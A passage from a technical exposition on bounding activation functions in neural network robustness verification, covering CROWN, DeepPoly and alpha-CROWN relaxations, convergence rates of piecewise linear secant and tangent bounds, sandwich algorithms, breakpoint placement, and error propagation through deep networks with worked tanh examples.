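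DeepPoly's choice does better when the worst input is at the right endpoint. For the output tanh(x) on [0, 2], DeepPoly's upper bound equals the true maximum, 0.964, while the midpoint tangent gives a higher bound. DeepPoly's lines for sigmoid and tanh never leave the range from s(l) to s(u). DeepPoly relies on this because it stores an interval for every neuron's output, and that interval must contain everything the two lines allow. For ReLU, it uses whichever of α = 0 and α = 1 gives the smaller area, as CROWN does except in a tie. When α = 1, the lower line falls to l at the left endpoint, so DeepPoly must record the output interval as [l, u] even though ReLU is never negative.

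### Why only one line per side

Two lower lines describe ReLU better than one, but Singh and colleagues explain that DeepPoly keeps only one because the number of bounds would otherwise grow exponentially. If each of two neurons has two lower lines, their sum has four lower bounds, one for each combination. A sum with p positive weights has 2^p, and every further layer multiplies the number. With one line per side, each quantity has one upper and one lower bound at every stage.

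A general linear programming solver can handle both lower lines at once. It treats every neuron's value as an unknown, takes all the lines as constraints, and finds the largest or smallest output they allow. But it is much slower than back-substitution, and Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the two methods give the same bound when each neuron has only one line per side. Which single line is best to keep depends on the output being bounded.

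### Optimising the lines by gradient descent

The midpoint tangent minimises the area on each neuron, but it doesn't give the best bound on y. Move the second neuron's tangent point from 0.5 to some other t in [0, 1]. As long as the coefficient of x in the lower bound stays positive, the bound takes its minimum at x = 0, where it equals

−[tanh(t) − t(1 − tanh²(t))].

At t = 0.5 this bound is −0.069, and its derivative with respect to t is −0.363, so a smaller t gives a better bound. A gradient step of size 0.5 moves t to 0.318 and raises the bound to −0.020. A second step moves t to 0.230 and raises the bound to −0.008. The best value is −0.005, at t ≈ 0.192, where the coefficient of x reaches zero. The area between the curve and the line above it is larger at this t than with the midpoint tangent. *Fastened CROWN* (2019), which searched over bounding lines for sigmoid and ReLU, likewise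 found that tighter lines on the neurons can give looser bounds at the output.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, apply this idea to every ReLU in a network at once. Each neuron whose interval crosses zero contributes one adjustable slope α. Back-substitution turns a full set of slopes α into a linear lower bound L(x, α) on the output, and the verifier looks for

max over α of min over x in the box of L(x, α).

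The inner minimum has a closed form, so a program can improve all the slopes together by gradient steps on a GPU, keeping each within [0, 1]. (The paper prints the outer maximum as a minimum, which would select the worst slopes.) Every α in this range gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time and keep the best bound found. This method is the basis of α-CROWN.

Smooth functions need a different parameter, which for S-shaped functions is the tangent point, restricted to the range in which the tangent stays on the correct side of the curve. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends this to sine and GELU. For GELU on an interval that crosses zero, it keeps the secant as the upper line and optimises the tangent below. Two binary searches find the limits for the tangent point, one where the tangent passes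 through the left endpoint of the graph and one where it passes through the right endpoint.

Kern and colleagues can optimise the slope m itself with their shifting method. Tanh has slope m at z = ±artanh(√(1 − m)). Their paper prints arctan instead of artanh, and using the printed formula would make the bounds unsound. With m = 0.381 on [0, 2], the correct formula gives z = 1.063 and a shift of 0.382. The printed formula gives z = 0.667 and a shift of 0.329, so the supposed upper line falls up to 0.053 below tanh.

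### The gap that remains on a fixed box

Optimisation lowers the upper bound in the example from 0.420 to 0.382, and no choice of lines can lower it further. This follows from the values at x = 1.063, where any sound upper line for the first neuron is at least tanh(1.063) = 0.787. Any sound lower line for the second neuron is at most 0 at x = 0 and at most 0.762 at x = 2, so at x = 1.063 it can't exceed the secant's value of 0.405. The difference between the two lines there, and therefore the upper bound on y, is at least 0.382, although y itself never exceeds 0.300. The same argument at x = 0.384 shows that no choice of lines gives a lower bound above −0.005.

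| Bounds on y = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) over [0, 2] | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.762 | 0.964 |
| DeepPoly, with secants below | −0.342 | 0.823 |
| CROWN, with midpoint tangents | −0.069 | 0.420 |
| Best possible single lines | −0.005 | 0.382 |
| True range | 0 | 0.300 |

The optimised lines can thus prove that y stays below 0.4, which the midpoint tangents can't. But even the optimised lines can't prove that y stays below 0.35, although it does.

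A similar limit applies to larger networks. Xu and colleagues explain that, for a ReLU network with fixed pre-activation intervals, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses the whole triangle relaxation for every neuron. *SoK* (2020), a survey of methods for certifying robustness, places CROWN and DeepPoly among methods whose bounds can't be tighter than that program's. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) calls this limit a barrier and reports that even the best relaxation of this kind left a gap in its experiments.

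Xu and colleagues can get tighter bounds than a linear program built on the original intervals, because they also choose slopes that tighten the pre-activation intervals in the middle of the network, and narrower intervals allow lines closer to the activation. This improvement also has a limit, and it doesn't occur in the worked example, where both pre-activation intervals are already exact.

On a fixed box, CROWN and DeepPoly each make a fixed number of passes through the network and have no partition to refine, so a second run would return the same numbers. α-CROWN does iterate, but its bounds approach those of the best available lines rather than the true range of the output. More computing time can't remove the gap of 0.082 at the top of the example's range, because there is no mesh width h to reduce.

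In both original papers, the method runs repeatedly, each time on a different box. Zhang and colleagues use binary search to find the largest ε that CROWN can certify around an input, and recompute every interval and line for each ε they try. Singh and colleagues verify rotated images by dividing the range of angles into smaller ranges and running DeepPoly on each. This refinement takes place outside DeepPoly, which still draws one line per side on every neuron in each run.

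## Proofs that the bounds on one activation converge, and how fast

Using one upper and one lower line to bound an activation function across a whole pre-activation interval leaves a gap that no choice of lines removes. Dividing the interval into pieces and bounding the function on each one shrinks the gap. For a smooth activation function, halving the width of every piece cuts the largest gap to about a quarter. The proof is short and needs only a limit on how sharply the function bends.

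### The rate for smooth functions

Let f have a second derivative f″, the rate at which its slope changes, and suppose |f″| ≤ M on a piece [l, u] of width h. To see how far f can stray from its secant S, compare the difference with the parabola

p(z) = (M/2)(z − l)(u − z),

which is zero at l and u and has second derivative −M. The function f − S − p has second derivative f″ + M, which is never negative, so it is convex. It is also zero at both endpoints, and a convex function never rises above its secant, so f − S ≤ p. The same argument for S − f − p, whose second derivative is M − f″, gives S − f ≤ p. The parabola peaks at the midpoint, where both brackets equal h/2, and therefore

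|f(z) − S(z)| ≤ Mh²/8 for every z in [l, u].

The two endpoint tangents satisfy the same limit. Because the slope of f changes by at most M per unit, f differs from its tangent at l by at most M(z − l)²/2, and from its tangent at u by at most M(u − z)²/2. On a convex or concave piece, the tangent bound at each z is whichever of the two tangents is closer to f. Every z lies within h/2 of an endpoint, so the gap is at most (M/2)(h/2)² = Mh²/8, wherever the tangents cross.

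Kofnov and colleagues add a midpoint on the secant side, so each secant spans only h/2 and the error bound on that side drops to Mh²/32. The error bound on the tangent side stays at Mh²/8, so the larger of the two doesn't improve. The constant 1/8 can't be lowered in general for either a single secant or the endpoint tangents, since for f(z) = z² both differ from f at the midpoint by exactly Mh²/8.

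*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) gives the second derivative of tanh as −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)). Its absolute value is largest at z ≈ 0.66, where tanh(z) = 1/√3, so M = 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770. The table compares the limits with the actual largest gaps on [0, 2].

| Equal pieces | Limit Mh²/8 | Secants, actual | Endpoint tangents, actual | Limit Mh²/32 | Secants with midpoints, actual |
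|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.283 | 0.176 | 0.0962 | 0.0817 |
| 2 | 0.0962 | 0.0817 | 0.0598 | 0.0241 | 0.0233 |
| 4 | 0.0241 | 0.0233 | 0.0225 | 0.00601 | 0.00597 |
| 8 | 0.00601 | 0.00597 | 0.00590 | 0.00150 | 0.00150 |

With one piece, the limit overestimates the gap because tanh bends much less near 0 and 2 than at 0.66. With eight pieces, tanh bends almost equally throughout the piece with the largest gap, and the limit is within 2 percent of the true gap.

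Solving Mh²/8 ≤ ε for the number of equal pieces on an interval of length L gives

n ≥ L√(M/(8ε)).

For tanh on [0, 2], 20 pieces guarantee a gap of at most 0.001, and 621 pieces guarantee at most 0.000001. For the sigmoid on the same interval, 7 pieces are enough for a gap of at most 0.001, because σ(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2 and its M is therefore one eighth of tanh's.

The gap shrinks in proportion to h² because the bounds are sloped lines. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) describes an early verifier by Pulina and Tacchella that cut the domain into equal pieces and bounded the activation on each piece by constants. With constant bounds, the gap shrinks only in proportion to h. On [0, 2] with eight pieces, constant bounds on tanh differ from it by up to 0.245, about forty times the largest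 error of the secants.

### Convergence without a second derivative

The secants of any continuous function f on a closed, bounded interval converge to f as the mesh of the partition goes to zero. Such a function is uniformly continuous, so for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f changes by less than ε between any two points less than δ apart. If the mesh is below δ, then on each piece [l, u], f(l) and f(u) are both within ε of f(z) for every z in the piece. The secant's height at z lies between f(l) and f(u), so it is also within ε of f(z). The same δ works for every z in the interval, so the convergence is uniform.

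This argument gives no rate, because δ may have to shrink very fast as ε shrinks. But if f has Lipschitz constant K, the argument shows that the gap is at most Kh. It does not prove soundness, because the secant approaches f even on pieces where the two cross.

Tangents require slopes, though not a second derivative. Let f be convex or concave on [l, u], with finite one-sided slopes at the endpoints, and let D be the size of the change in slope from l to u. The distance between the secant and the tangent bound is zero at l and u and changes linearly on either side of the crossing point c, where its slope changes by D. Its graph is a tent of height

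D(c − l)(u − c)/h ≤ hD/4.

Since f lies between the two bounds, neither gap can exceed hD/4. Rote (1992) builds a theory on this inequality in *The Convergence Rate of the Sandwich Algorithm for Approximating Convex Functions*. If |f″| ≤ M, then D ≤ Mh, and the distance between the bounds is at most Mh²/4, which is also the sum of the separate limits on the two gaps. If the slope is only continuous, D still goes to zero with the mesh, so the distance between the bounds shrinks faster than h. At a kink, D does not go to zero, and the inequality guarantees only a rate proportional to h.

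### Dini's theorem and nested refinement

Kofnov and colleagues prove uniform convergence differently, using Dini's theorem. Under this theorem, a sequence of continuous functions on a compact domain converges uniformly if it converges pointwise to a continuous limit and is monotone, meaning that the values at each point never decrease or never increase.

For any ε > 0, the gap at each z drops below ε at some stage, and by continuity it is also below ε on a small neighbourhood of z at that stage. By compactness, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the domain. Monotonicity ensures that the gap does not grow again in the neighbourhoods where it dropped earlier, so at the latest of their stages it is below ε everywhere.

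Upper bounds must therefore never rise at any point as the partition changes, and lower bounds must never fall. Increasing the number of segments doesn't ensure this for every partition, although Kofnov and colleagues state that it does. Take tanh on [0, 2] with one secant per piece. With two equal pieces, z = 1 is a breakpoint, so the lower bound there equals tanh(1) = 0.762. With three equal pieces, the breakpoints are 0, 2/3, 4/3 and 2, and the lower bound at z = 1 falls to 0.726. The upper bound, made of endpoint tangents, rises there from 0.762 to 0.789. Both bounds get worse at z = 1 even though the largest secant gap over the whole interval shrinks from 0.082 to 0.035. With the extra midpoint on the secant side, the same problem occurs at z = 0.5, where the lower bound touches tanh with two pieces but is 0.010 below it with three.

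Nested refinement avoids this. Let f be convex on [l, u] and add a breakpoint m. The endpoints of the two new secants lie on or below the old secant, so the new secants do too. On [l, m], the new lower bound uses the tangents at l and m instead of those at l and u. The tangent at u passes on or below f at m and is at least as steep as the tangent at m, so it lies no higher than that tangent to the left of m. Replacing it therefore doesn't loosen the bound, and the same holds on [m, u] by symmetry. For concave f, the same argument applies with the inequalities reversed.

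For the version with midpoints, a refinement must keep the old midpoints as points of contact, as well as the old breakpoints, to guarantee monotone convergence. Splitting [0, 1] at 1/3 moves the midpoints to 1/6 and 2/3, and the secant bound loses its contact at 1/2. Splitting every piece in half keeps all the old contacts. In a conference presentation of their method, Kofnov and colleagues show the sigmoid with 4, 8, 20 and 36 subsegments and describe the convergence as monotone. If the subsegments on each side of zero are equally wide, only the step from 4 to 8 is nested. Their theorem still holds, since its claim is only that some monotone sequence of bounds exists, and repeated halving produces one.

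The direct estimate needs weaker assumptions than Dini's theorem. If the function is convex or concave on every piece and its second derivative there is bounded in absolute value by M, the bounds converge whenever the mesh h goes to zero, and the breakpoints of successive partitions need not be related. Dini's theorem also assumes pointwise convergence, which monotonicity alone does not guarantee. For example, if a verifier keeps halving the pieces to the right of z = 1 and never splits those to the left, the bounds improve monotonically but never close the gap on the left. The natural way to prove pointwise convergence is to show that the gap at z is at most Mh²/8, which already proves uniform convergence because this bound does not depend on z.

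Nested refinement still has a practical advantage. Any inequality about f that follows from the coarse bounds also follows from the fine ones, which is not guaranteed when the partitions are not nested.

### Functions that break the conditions

ReLU has a kink at zero. On a piece [l, u] of width h that contains the kink, the largest gap between ReLU and its secant is −lu/(u − l), which equals h/4 when zero is the midpoint. If [−1, 1] is divided into n equal pieces and n is odd, zero is the midpoint of one piece and the largest gap is 1/(2n). If n is even, zero is a breakpoint and the gap vanishes. Two, three, four and five pieces give gaps of 0, 1/6, 0 and 1/10. The bounds still converge uniformly, but at the slower rate, proportional to h.

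The square root on [0, 1] is continuous and concave, but its slope is infinite at zero. On the first piece, [0, h], the graph has no tangent line of finite slope at the left endpoint, so the construction with two endpoint tangents breaks down. The secant is z/√h, and its distance from √z is greatest at z = h/4, where it equals

√h/2 − √h/4 = √h/4.

Reducing the secant gap to 0.001 takes 62,500 equal pieces. On the first piece, a verifier could use the tangent at h alone as the upper bound. This bound is sound, and its gap at zero is √h/2. The bounds therefore still converge, but they no longer touch the function at every breakpoint.

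On an unbounded domain, secant bounds can fail to converge uniformly even for a smooth convex function. The exponential's secant gap on [l, l + h] is e^l times its gap on [0, h]. With h = 0.1, the gap is 0.0013 on [0, 0.1] and about 640,000 on [20, 20.1]. The secants converge at each fixed z as h shrinks, but the largest gap over the real line is infinite for every h.

Many activation functions are easier to approximate because they approach a straight line at each end. When they do so monotonically from some point on, *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) approximates them by piecewise polynomials to any chosen tolerance over the whole real line. For example, tanh stays within 0.0007 of 1 beyond z = 4, so at that tolerance a single piece covers everything to the right. In verification every pre-activation interval is bounded, but an exponential still needs many pieces when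 the upper limit u is large, because M is then e^u.

The least obvious condition is that the function must have finitely many convex and concave parts. Set f(0) = 0 and, for other x near zero,

f(x) = x + x⁵ sin(1/x).

Its second derivative is (20x³ − x) sin(1/x) − 8x² cos(1/x), which tends to 0 as x → 0, so f is twice continuously differentiable. f is also increasing near zero. But close to zero, the term −x sin(1/x) dominates the second derivative and changes sign infinitely often. There are 28 inflection points between 0.01 and 0.1, and infinitely many between 0 and 0.01, so a procedure that first cuts the interval at every inflection point never finishes. Kofnov and colleagues assume piecewise differentiability in their paper and two continuous derivatives on each piece in their presentation, and f satisfies both assumptions.

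The estimate Mh²/8 still holds here, because its proof for secants never uses the convexity of f. But the secant itself may not be a sound bound. If h = 1/(kπ) for a whole number k, the secant over [0, h] is the line x, which f crosses infinitely often. Raising each secant by Mh²/8 gives a sound upper bound, and lowering it by the same amount gives a sound lower bound. These bounds are Mh²/4 apart and converge uniformly at the usual rate, and constructing them doesn't require finding inflection points. However, they no longer touch f at the breakpoints and may leave its range.

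### Sandwich algorithms

Long before neural network verification, optimisation researchers used the same pair of bounds to approximate convex functions that are expensive to evaluate. Their method, the sandwich algorithm, computes the function's value and slope at both ends of an interval, which gives the secant and the two endpoint tangents. It then picks a new point in the interval, computes the value and slope there, and repeats this step on the piece where the bounds are furthest apart. It works equally well for concave functions.

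Rote analyses four rules for choosing the new point:

- interval bisection takes the midpoint of the piece;
- slope bisection takes the point where the slope is the average of the two endpoint slopes;
- the maximum error rule takes the point where the endpoint tangents cross;
- the chord rule takes the point where the slope equals the secant's, which is where the secant is furthest from the function.

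Let L now be the length of the whole interval and D the total change in slope across it. After n evaluations, including the two at the ends, the largest distance between the bounds is at most 9LD/(8n²) under either bisection rule and at most LD/n² under the other two rules. *Sandwich approximation of univariate convex functions* (Burkard, Hamacher and Rote, 1991) had already shown that about √(9LD/(8ε)) iterations are enough for accuracy ε, without assuming that the function is differentiable. *Approximation of convex curves* (Fruhwirth, Burkard and Rote, 1989) gives a related result for curves in the plane, where the distance also falls as the inverse square of the number of points.

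These theorems recover the quadratic rate even for functions with kinks, where equal pieces may only achieve 1/n. The reason lies in how the product of width and slope change behaves under splitting. A piece of width w and slope change d has bounds at most wd/4 apart, so it needs no further work once wd ≤ 4ε. If the algorithm splits it into pieces with widths w₁ and w₂ and slope changes d₁ and d₂, then

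√(w₁d₁) + √(w₂d₂) ≤ √(wd).

The sum of √(wd) over all pieces therefore never exceeds its starting value, √(LD). Each piece that is still too loose contributes more than 2√ε to that sum, so at most √(LD)/(2√ε) such pieces can exist at once. Rote uses induction to turn this into a bound on the number of evaluations.

If the whole function were known in advance, one could choose n − 1 pieces with equal products wd, and the guarantee would be LD/(4(n − 1)²). For large n, the sandwich rules' guarantees are 4 or 4.5 times as large as this best possible one. No method of this kind can guarantee a faster rate than 1/n², because a parabola has the same second derivative everywhere, so concentrating points in some regions doesn't help.

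On tanh over [0, 2], LD is 1.859. Nine evaluations with interval bisection happen to produce the eight equal pieces in the table above. The distance between the secants and the tangents is at most 0.012, below the guaranteed maximum of 0.026.

The parabola also shows why the largest distance can shrink unevenly. On [0, 1], all four rules halve pieces of z². After 16 evaluations, one piece is still twice as wide as the others, and the largest distance is 0.0078, which equals the guarantee LD/n². The 17th evaluation splits that piece and cuts the distance to 0.0020. A verifier that stops at an arbitrary number of pieces can therefore miss a large improvement that one more split would give.

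None of the four rules is best for every function. Rote constructs a convex function on an interval of length 2^k that is flat except on the leftmost stretch of length 1. Interval bisection takes k − 1 steps to isolate the bend, while each of the other rules reproduces the function exactly in one step. Similar constructions make any chosen subset of the rules perform badly. The rules differ much less in ordinary use. Rote tested them on ten trade-off curves from network flow problems, each made of about 4,550 straight pieces, and multiplied the error by n² to make different stages comparable. Over evaluations 201 to 400, this scaled error averaged 328 for interval bisection, 309 for the maximum error rule, 274 for slope bisection and 267 for the chord rule. The test curves gave the two rules that choose by slope some advantage, because those rules eventually reproduce a piecewise linear function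 exactly.

Siem, den Hertog and Hoffmann (2007) build sandwich bounds from function values alone, for cases where slopes are not available. They prove that these bounds converge quadratically under certain conditions on the derivatives and linearly under others. Avoiding slopes has little benefit for the standard activation functions, because computing the slope takes no more work than computing the value.

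### Where to put the breakpoints

Activation functions are an easier case because the whole function is known beforehand, so a verifier can choose all its breakpoints at once. To minimise the largest gap, it should make the gaps on all pieces equal, as *Optimal breakpoint selection method for piecewise linear approximation* (2024) proves for secants. If one piece had a larger gap than its neighbour, moving their shared breakpoint to shorten that piece would reduce the larger gap and increase the smaller one.

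Equal gaps determine how densely the breakpoints should lie. A short piece of width w near z has a secant gap of about |f″(z)|w²/8. Setting this equal to ε everywhere gives w = √(8ε/|f″(z)|), so the density of breakpoints is proportional to √|f″|. Adding up the pieces and solving for ε gives

ε ≈ (∫√|f″(z)| dz)² / (8n²).

For tanh on [0, 2] this is 0.217/n², compared with 0.385/n² for equal pieces. Good placement therefore reduces the number of pieces needed by about a quarter, but it does not change the convergence rate.

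The gain is much larger where the curvature is unbounded. For √z on [0, 1], the formula puts the breakpoints at (i/n)⁴, and the largest secant gap is below 1/(2n²). A gap of 0.001 takes 23 of these pieces instead of 62,500 equal ones. Rote gives z^(3/2) as another function for which equal pieces converge more slowly than the quadratic rate. Its slope is finite at zero, but its second derivative is unbounded near zero, and the first of n equal pieces has a secant gap of 4/(27n^(3/2)).

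*On the Algebraic Complexity of Optimal Polynomial Approximation Constants* (2026) reports computed errors for √(1 + t²) with optimised breakpoints. For four linear pieces on [0, 1], the breakpoints are about 0.21, 0.44 and 0.69, slightly closer together near zero, where the function bends most. Accuracy rises from 4.3 bits with 1 piece to 6.4, 8.5, 10.5 and 12.3 bits with 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. Each doubling therefore adds about two bits, which divides the error by about four. Quadratic pieces gain about three bits per doubling, but a verifier that uses them loses the linear bounds that back-substitution needs.

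The right density depends on how one measures the error. *Optimal Piecewise Linear Function Approximation for GPU-based Applications* (Berjón, Gallego and colleagues, 2015) derives a density proportional to |f″|^(2/5) because it minimises the mean-square error of fast function evaluation on graphics processors. The mean-square error can be small even when the error is large on a short stretch. The worst input may lie on that stretch, so a verifier should use the exponent 1/2.

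A program can also place breakpoints without a formula for f″, for example by fixing a tolerance and extending each piece until its error reaches that tolerance. Kern and colleagues do roughly this when they enclose functions such as GELU between piecewise linear bounds, because each extra segment slows the later search for good slopes.

Schwartz and colleagues fix the number of pieces and minimize the error. They study networks that learn a separate activation function at each neuron, so they can't use a standard table of breakpoints. Their algorithm, which goes back to Richard Bellman, restricts the breakpoints to a fine grid and computes the error of the secant between every two grid points. To find the best partition into k pieces, it tries every end for the first piece and combines each with the best partition of the remainder into k − 1 pieces. One run gives the least error for every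 number of pieces up to k, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of grid points. The verifier then bounds the activation by the secants shifted up and down by that error, so the activation need not be convex or concave on each piece.

The secant error must then hold between the grid points as well as on them. Schwartz and colleagues derive a correction for this but leave it out of their experiments, where they sample each function at 1,000 points and judge the difference negligible, so the resulting bounds are not strictly proved sound. The estimate for smooth functions would fix this with a small correction. Between two grid points a distance g apart, the difference between the activation and its piecewise linear approximation has second derivative f″, so it can exceed its larger value at those two points by at most Mg²/8. With M = 1 and an interval of length 10, adding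 0.000013 to every error would be enough.

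## Proofs that the bounds converge for a whole network

Once every activation function in a network has piecewise linear upper and lower bounds, a verifier can combine these bounds into two ReLU networks, one above the original network and one below it. Kofnov and colleagues prove that both networks converge uniformly to the original as the partitions get finer.

Their theorem concerns a feedforward network F whose activation functions are continuous and non-decreasing, with some smoothness that differs between versions of the paper. For such a network and a box B, there are ReLU networks Uₙ and Lₙ, with as many layers as F, such that

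Lₙ(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ Uₙ(x) for every x in B.

As n increases, Uₙ decreases, Lₙ increases, and both converge uniformly to F on the box.

The paper introduces the two sequences before the box, which implies that one pair works for every box. This is impossible for the exponential function, which is continuous and increasing. A decreasing sequence of ReLU networks that converges to eˣ at every x must stay above eˣ everywhere, but a ReLU network grows at most linearly. The construction starts from a given box, so the theorem should introduce the box before the sequences.

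### Building the two networks

Kofnov and colleagues first use interval propagation to find a pre-activation interval for every neuron. They divide each interval at the activation's inflection points and kinks, and into as many further segments as the user asks for. They bound the activation on each segment by two secants on one side and the endpoint tangents on the other. Where the activation is linear, both bounds equal it.

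The next step turns each bound into ReLU units. Let p be a piecewise linear function with breakpoints x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ and slopes a₁, …, aₙ, and set a₀ = 0. Then on [x₀, xₙ]

p(z) = p(x₀) + Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) · ReLU(z − xᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, n.

Each unit switches on at one breakpoint and adds the change of slope there. For example, the endpoint tangents of tanh on [0, 2] become

ReLU(z) − 0.929 · ReLU(z − 0.885).

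The formula gives a constant to the left of x₀. Schwartz and colleagues use a variant with one unit facing left, which reproduces a piecewise linear function on the whole real line. Both versions need n units for n pieces. The weighted sum after the units is linear, so it merges into the next layer's weight matrix, and the network gets wider but not deeper.

The bounding networks must also connect these units correctly from layer to layer. Let W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative entries of a weight matrix, like c⁺ and c⁻ in back-substitution. If v_up and v_low bound the previous layer's outputs, then

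z_up = W⁺v_up + W⁻v_low + b
z_low = W⁺v_low + W⁻v_up + b

bound the pre-activations, and the next outputs are v_up = s_up(z_up) and v_low = s_low(z_low), where s_up and s_low are the bounds on the activation s. A network with weights of both signs therefore needs an upper and a lower copy of most neurons. Zhang and colleagues use the same sign rule in CROWN, but with one line per side instead of every piece.

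The upper network is sound because

s(z) ≤ s(z_up) ≤ s_up(z_up).

The first inequality holds because s is non-decreasing, and the second because s_up lies above s. The lower network is sound for the same reasons.

### Gaps in the published proof

The paper only sketches the convergence proof, and several steps need repair. It argues that the bounds on each activation converge monotonically, uses Dini's theorem to show that this convergence is uniform, and concludes that the composition of all the layers also converges uniformly.

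The sketch gives no proof of its claim that the bounds converge to the activation at each point. Monotone sequences bounded by the activation do converge, but their limit may not be the activation. The main text relies on the universal approximation theorem, which states that for any ε > 0, some ReLU network comes within ε of a given continuous function on a bounded domain. That theorem doesn't establish that the secants and tangents form such a network, but the estimate Mh²/8 from the previous section does.

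Kofnov and colleagues also state that more segments reduce the error at every point, which the previous section refuted for a single tanh neuron. Since a single neuron is already a network, the claim fails for networks as well. Nested refinement restores it. If a finer partition gives s_up′ ≤ s_up and z_up′ ≤ z_up, then

s_up′(z_up′) ≤ s_up(z_up′) ≤ s_up(z_up),

because s_up is non-decreasing, and the improvement passes from layer to layer.

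Compositions of uniformly convergent functions may not converge uniformly on an unbounded domain. For example, x + 1/n converges uniformly to x on the real line, but its square differs from x² by 2x/n + 1/n², which is unbounded for every n. The sketch avoids this problem by working on bounded intervals, where a continuous activation is uniformly continuous, so small errors in its input cause uniformly small errors in its output.

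The smoothness assumption changed between versions. The first version assumes piecewise differentiable activations and describes exceptions as rare, naming the Weierstrass function, which is continuous but nowhere differentiable. But piecewise differentiability is not enough. Let w be a Weierstrass function with values between −2 and 2, and let f be the integral of 3 + w. Then f is increasing and differentiable everywhere, but its slope, 3 + w, is not monotone on any interval. So f is neither convex nor concave on any interval, and the construction can't be applied to it.

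The published version requires the activations to be piecewise twice continuously differentiable. In their conference slides, Kofnov and colleagues define this as having finitely many closed pieces with two continuous derivatives on each. This condition excludes f. It also guarantees finite slopes at the ends of every piece and the bound M on the second derivative that the quadratic rate needs. The condition is still too weak, because it allows the previous section's example x + x⁵ sin(1/x), which has infinitely many inflection points.

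The two sequences still exist. For every ε > 0, some ReLU network is within ε of F on the box, so adding ε to it gives an upper bound and subtracting ε gives a lower one. With slightly larger shifts and a fast enough decrease in ε, the sequences are also monotone. But this argument gives a verifier no way to find the network or check that its error is at most ε, while the secant and tangent construction provides a way to do both.

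### A direct proof with a rate

A direct estimate doesn't need Dini's theorem, and it gives the speed of convergence. Suppose every activation bound is within δ of s on its pre-activation interval, and s has Lipschitz constant K. Let ‖W‖ be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W, and let e be the largest gap between a layer's outputs and their bounds, over all its neurons and all inputs in the box.

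Each weight w passes on at most |w|e of this gap, so z_up exceeds z by at most ‖W‖e. Now split the next gap into two parts:

s_up(z_up) − s(z) = [s_up(z_up) − s(z_up)] + [s(z_up) − s(z)].

The first bracket is at most δ and the second at most K‖W‖e. The lower bounds satisfy the same estimate, so

e_next ≤ δ + K‖W‖e.

The input is known exactly, so the recursion starts from e = 0. If q is the largest value of K‖W‖ among the later hidden layers, the gap after m hidden layers is at most

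δ(1 + q + q² + … + q^(m−1)).

A final linear layer multiplies this by its ‖W‖. For smooth activations, δ ≤ Mh²/8, where h is the width of the widest piece in any neuron's partition. The gap at the output is therefore at most a constant times h², so the bounds converge uniformly as h → 0, even if the successive partitions are not nested.

That constant depends heavily on q. If q < 1, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − q), however deep the network is. If q = 1, it equals m, and if q > 1, it grows exponentially with depth.

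Schwartz and colleagues prove a finer version in which each neuron has its own approximation error. The output error is at most a weighted sum of the neurons' errors, where each weight measures how sensitive the output is to that neuron. They explain that this estimate is loose because it uses an activation's steepest slope over its whole interval and because it ignores cancellation between errors of opposite sign. Only the first reason applies to the bounding networks, where the gaps on both sides are never negative and the sign rule adds them all, so none of them cancel.

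The sensitivities also show where extra pieces help most. Schwartz and colleagues fix the total number of pieces and distribute them among the neurons to minimise the weighted sum. This is a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit), which they solve by dynamic programming in time proportional to the total budget times the number of neurons times the largest number of pieces allowed per neuron. If each neuron's error with n pieces falls as 1/n², calculus gives an approximate rule: the number of pieces should be proportional to the cube root of the product of the neuron's sensitivity and its error with one piece. If two neurons have the same one-piece error but one is eight times as sensitive, it should get about twice as many pieces.

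### Staying inside the next layer's domain

The recursion evaluates s_up at z_up, but s_up is only known to be within δ of s on the interval [l, u], so z_up has to lie in that interval. This is why Kofnov and colleagues require each bound to keep the activation's range. If every v_up and v_low stays within the output interval that interval propagation computed, the z_up and z_low that the sign rule gives stay within the next pre-activation interval.

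A sound lower bound can still fall outside the domain of the next function. Suppose a layer computes eᶻ for z in [−2, 2] and the next function is a logarithm. The tangent to eᶻ at the midpoint, 1 + z, is a sound lower bound, but it equals −1 at z = −2, where its logarithm is undefined. The larger of the two endpoint tangents never falls below e⁻² ≈ 0.135 on this interval, so using it as the lower bound always gives the logarithm a valid input.

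A verifier can also use bounds that go outside the range, such as secants shifted up and down, if it computes the next interval from the bounds themselves. The next function must then be defined on this wider interval, and its partition must cover the whole interval.

### A three-layer example

Take a chain with one tanh neuron per layer:

z₁ = x, with x in [0, 1], and zₖ₊₁ = 2 tanh(zₖ) − 0.451.

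The bias is chosen so that x ≈ 0.549 gives every neuron a pre-activation of 0.549 and an output of 0.5. The breakpoints are all multiples of 0.1 and the ends of each interval. With M = 0.770 and h = 0.1, δ is at most 0.00096, and since tanh has Lipschitz constant 1, q = 2. The limit after three layers is (1 + 2 + 4)δ, or 0.0067.

| Hidden layers | Limit from the recursion | Actual gap of the upper bound at x ≈ 0.549 |
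|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00096 | 0.00089 |
| 2 | 0.0029 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 0.0067 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.074 |

The error thus does grow exponentially with depth, though more slowly than in the recursion. The slope of tanh at 0.549 is 0.75, so each layer multiplies a small error by about 1.5. The recursion uses the steepest slope of tanh, which is 1, so it multiplies the error by 2.

Halving h cuts the three-layer limit to 0.0017. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.001 requires splitting the first neuron's interval into 26 equal pieces in the three-layer chain and 314 in the ten-layer chain. Because the error falls with the square of h, the number of pieces grows only with the square root of the constant.

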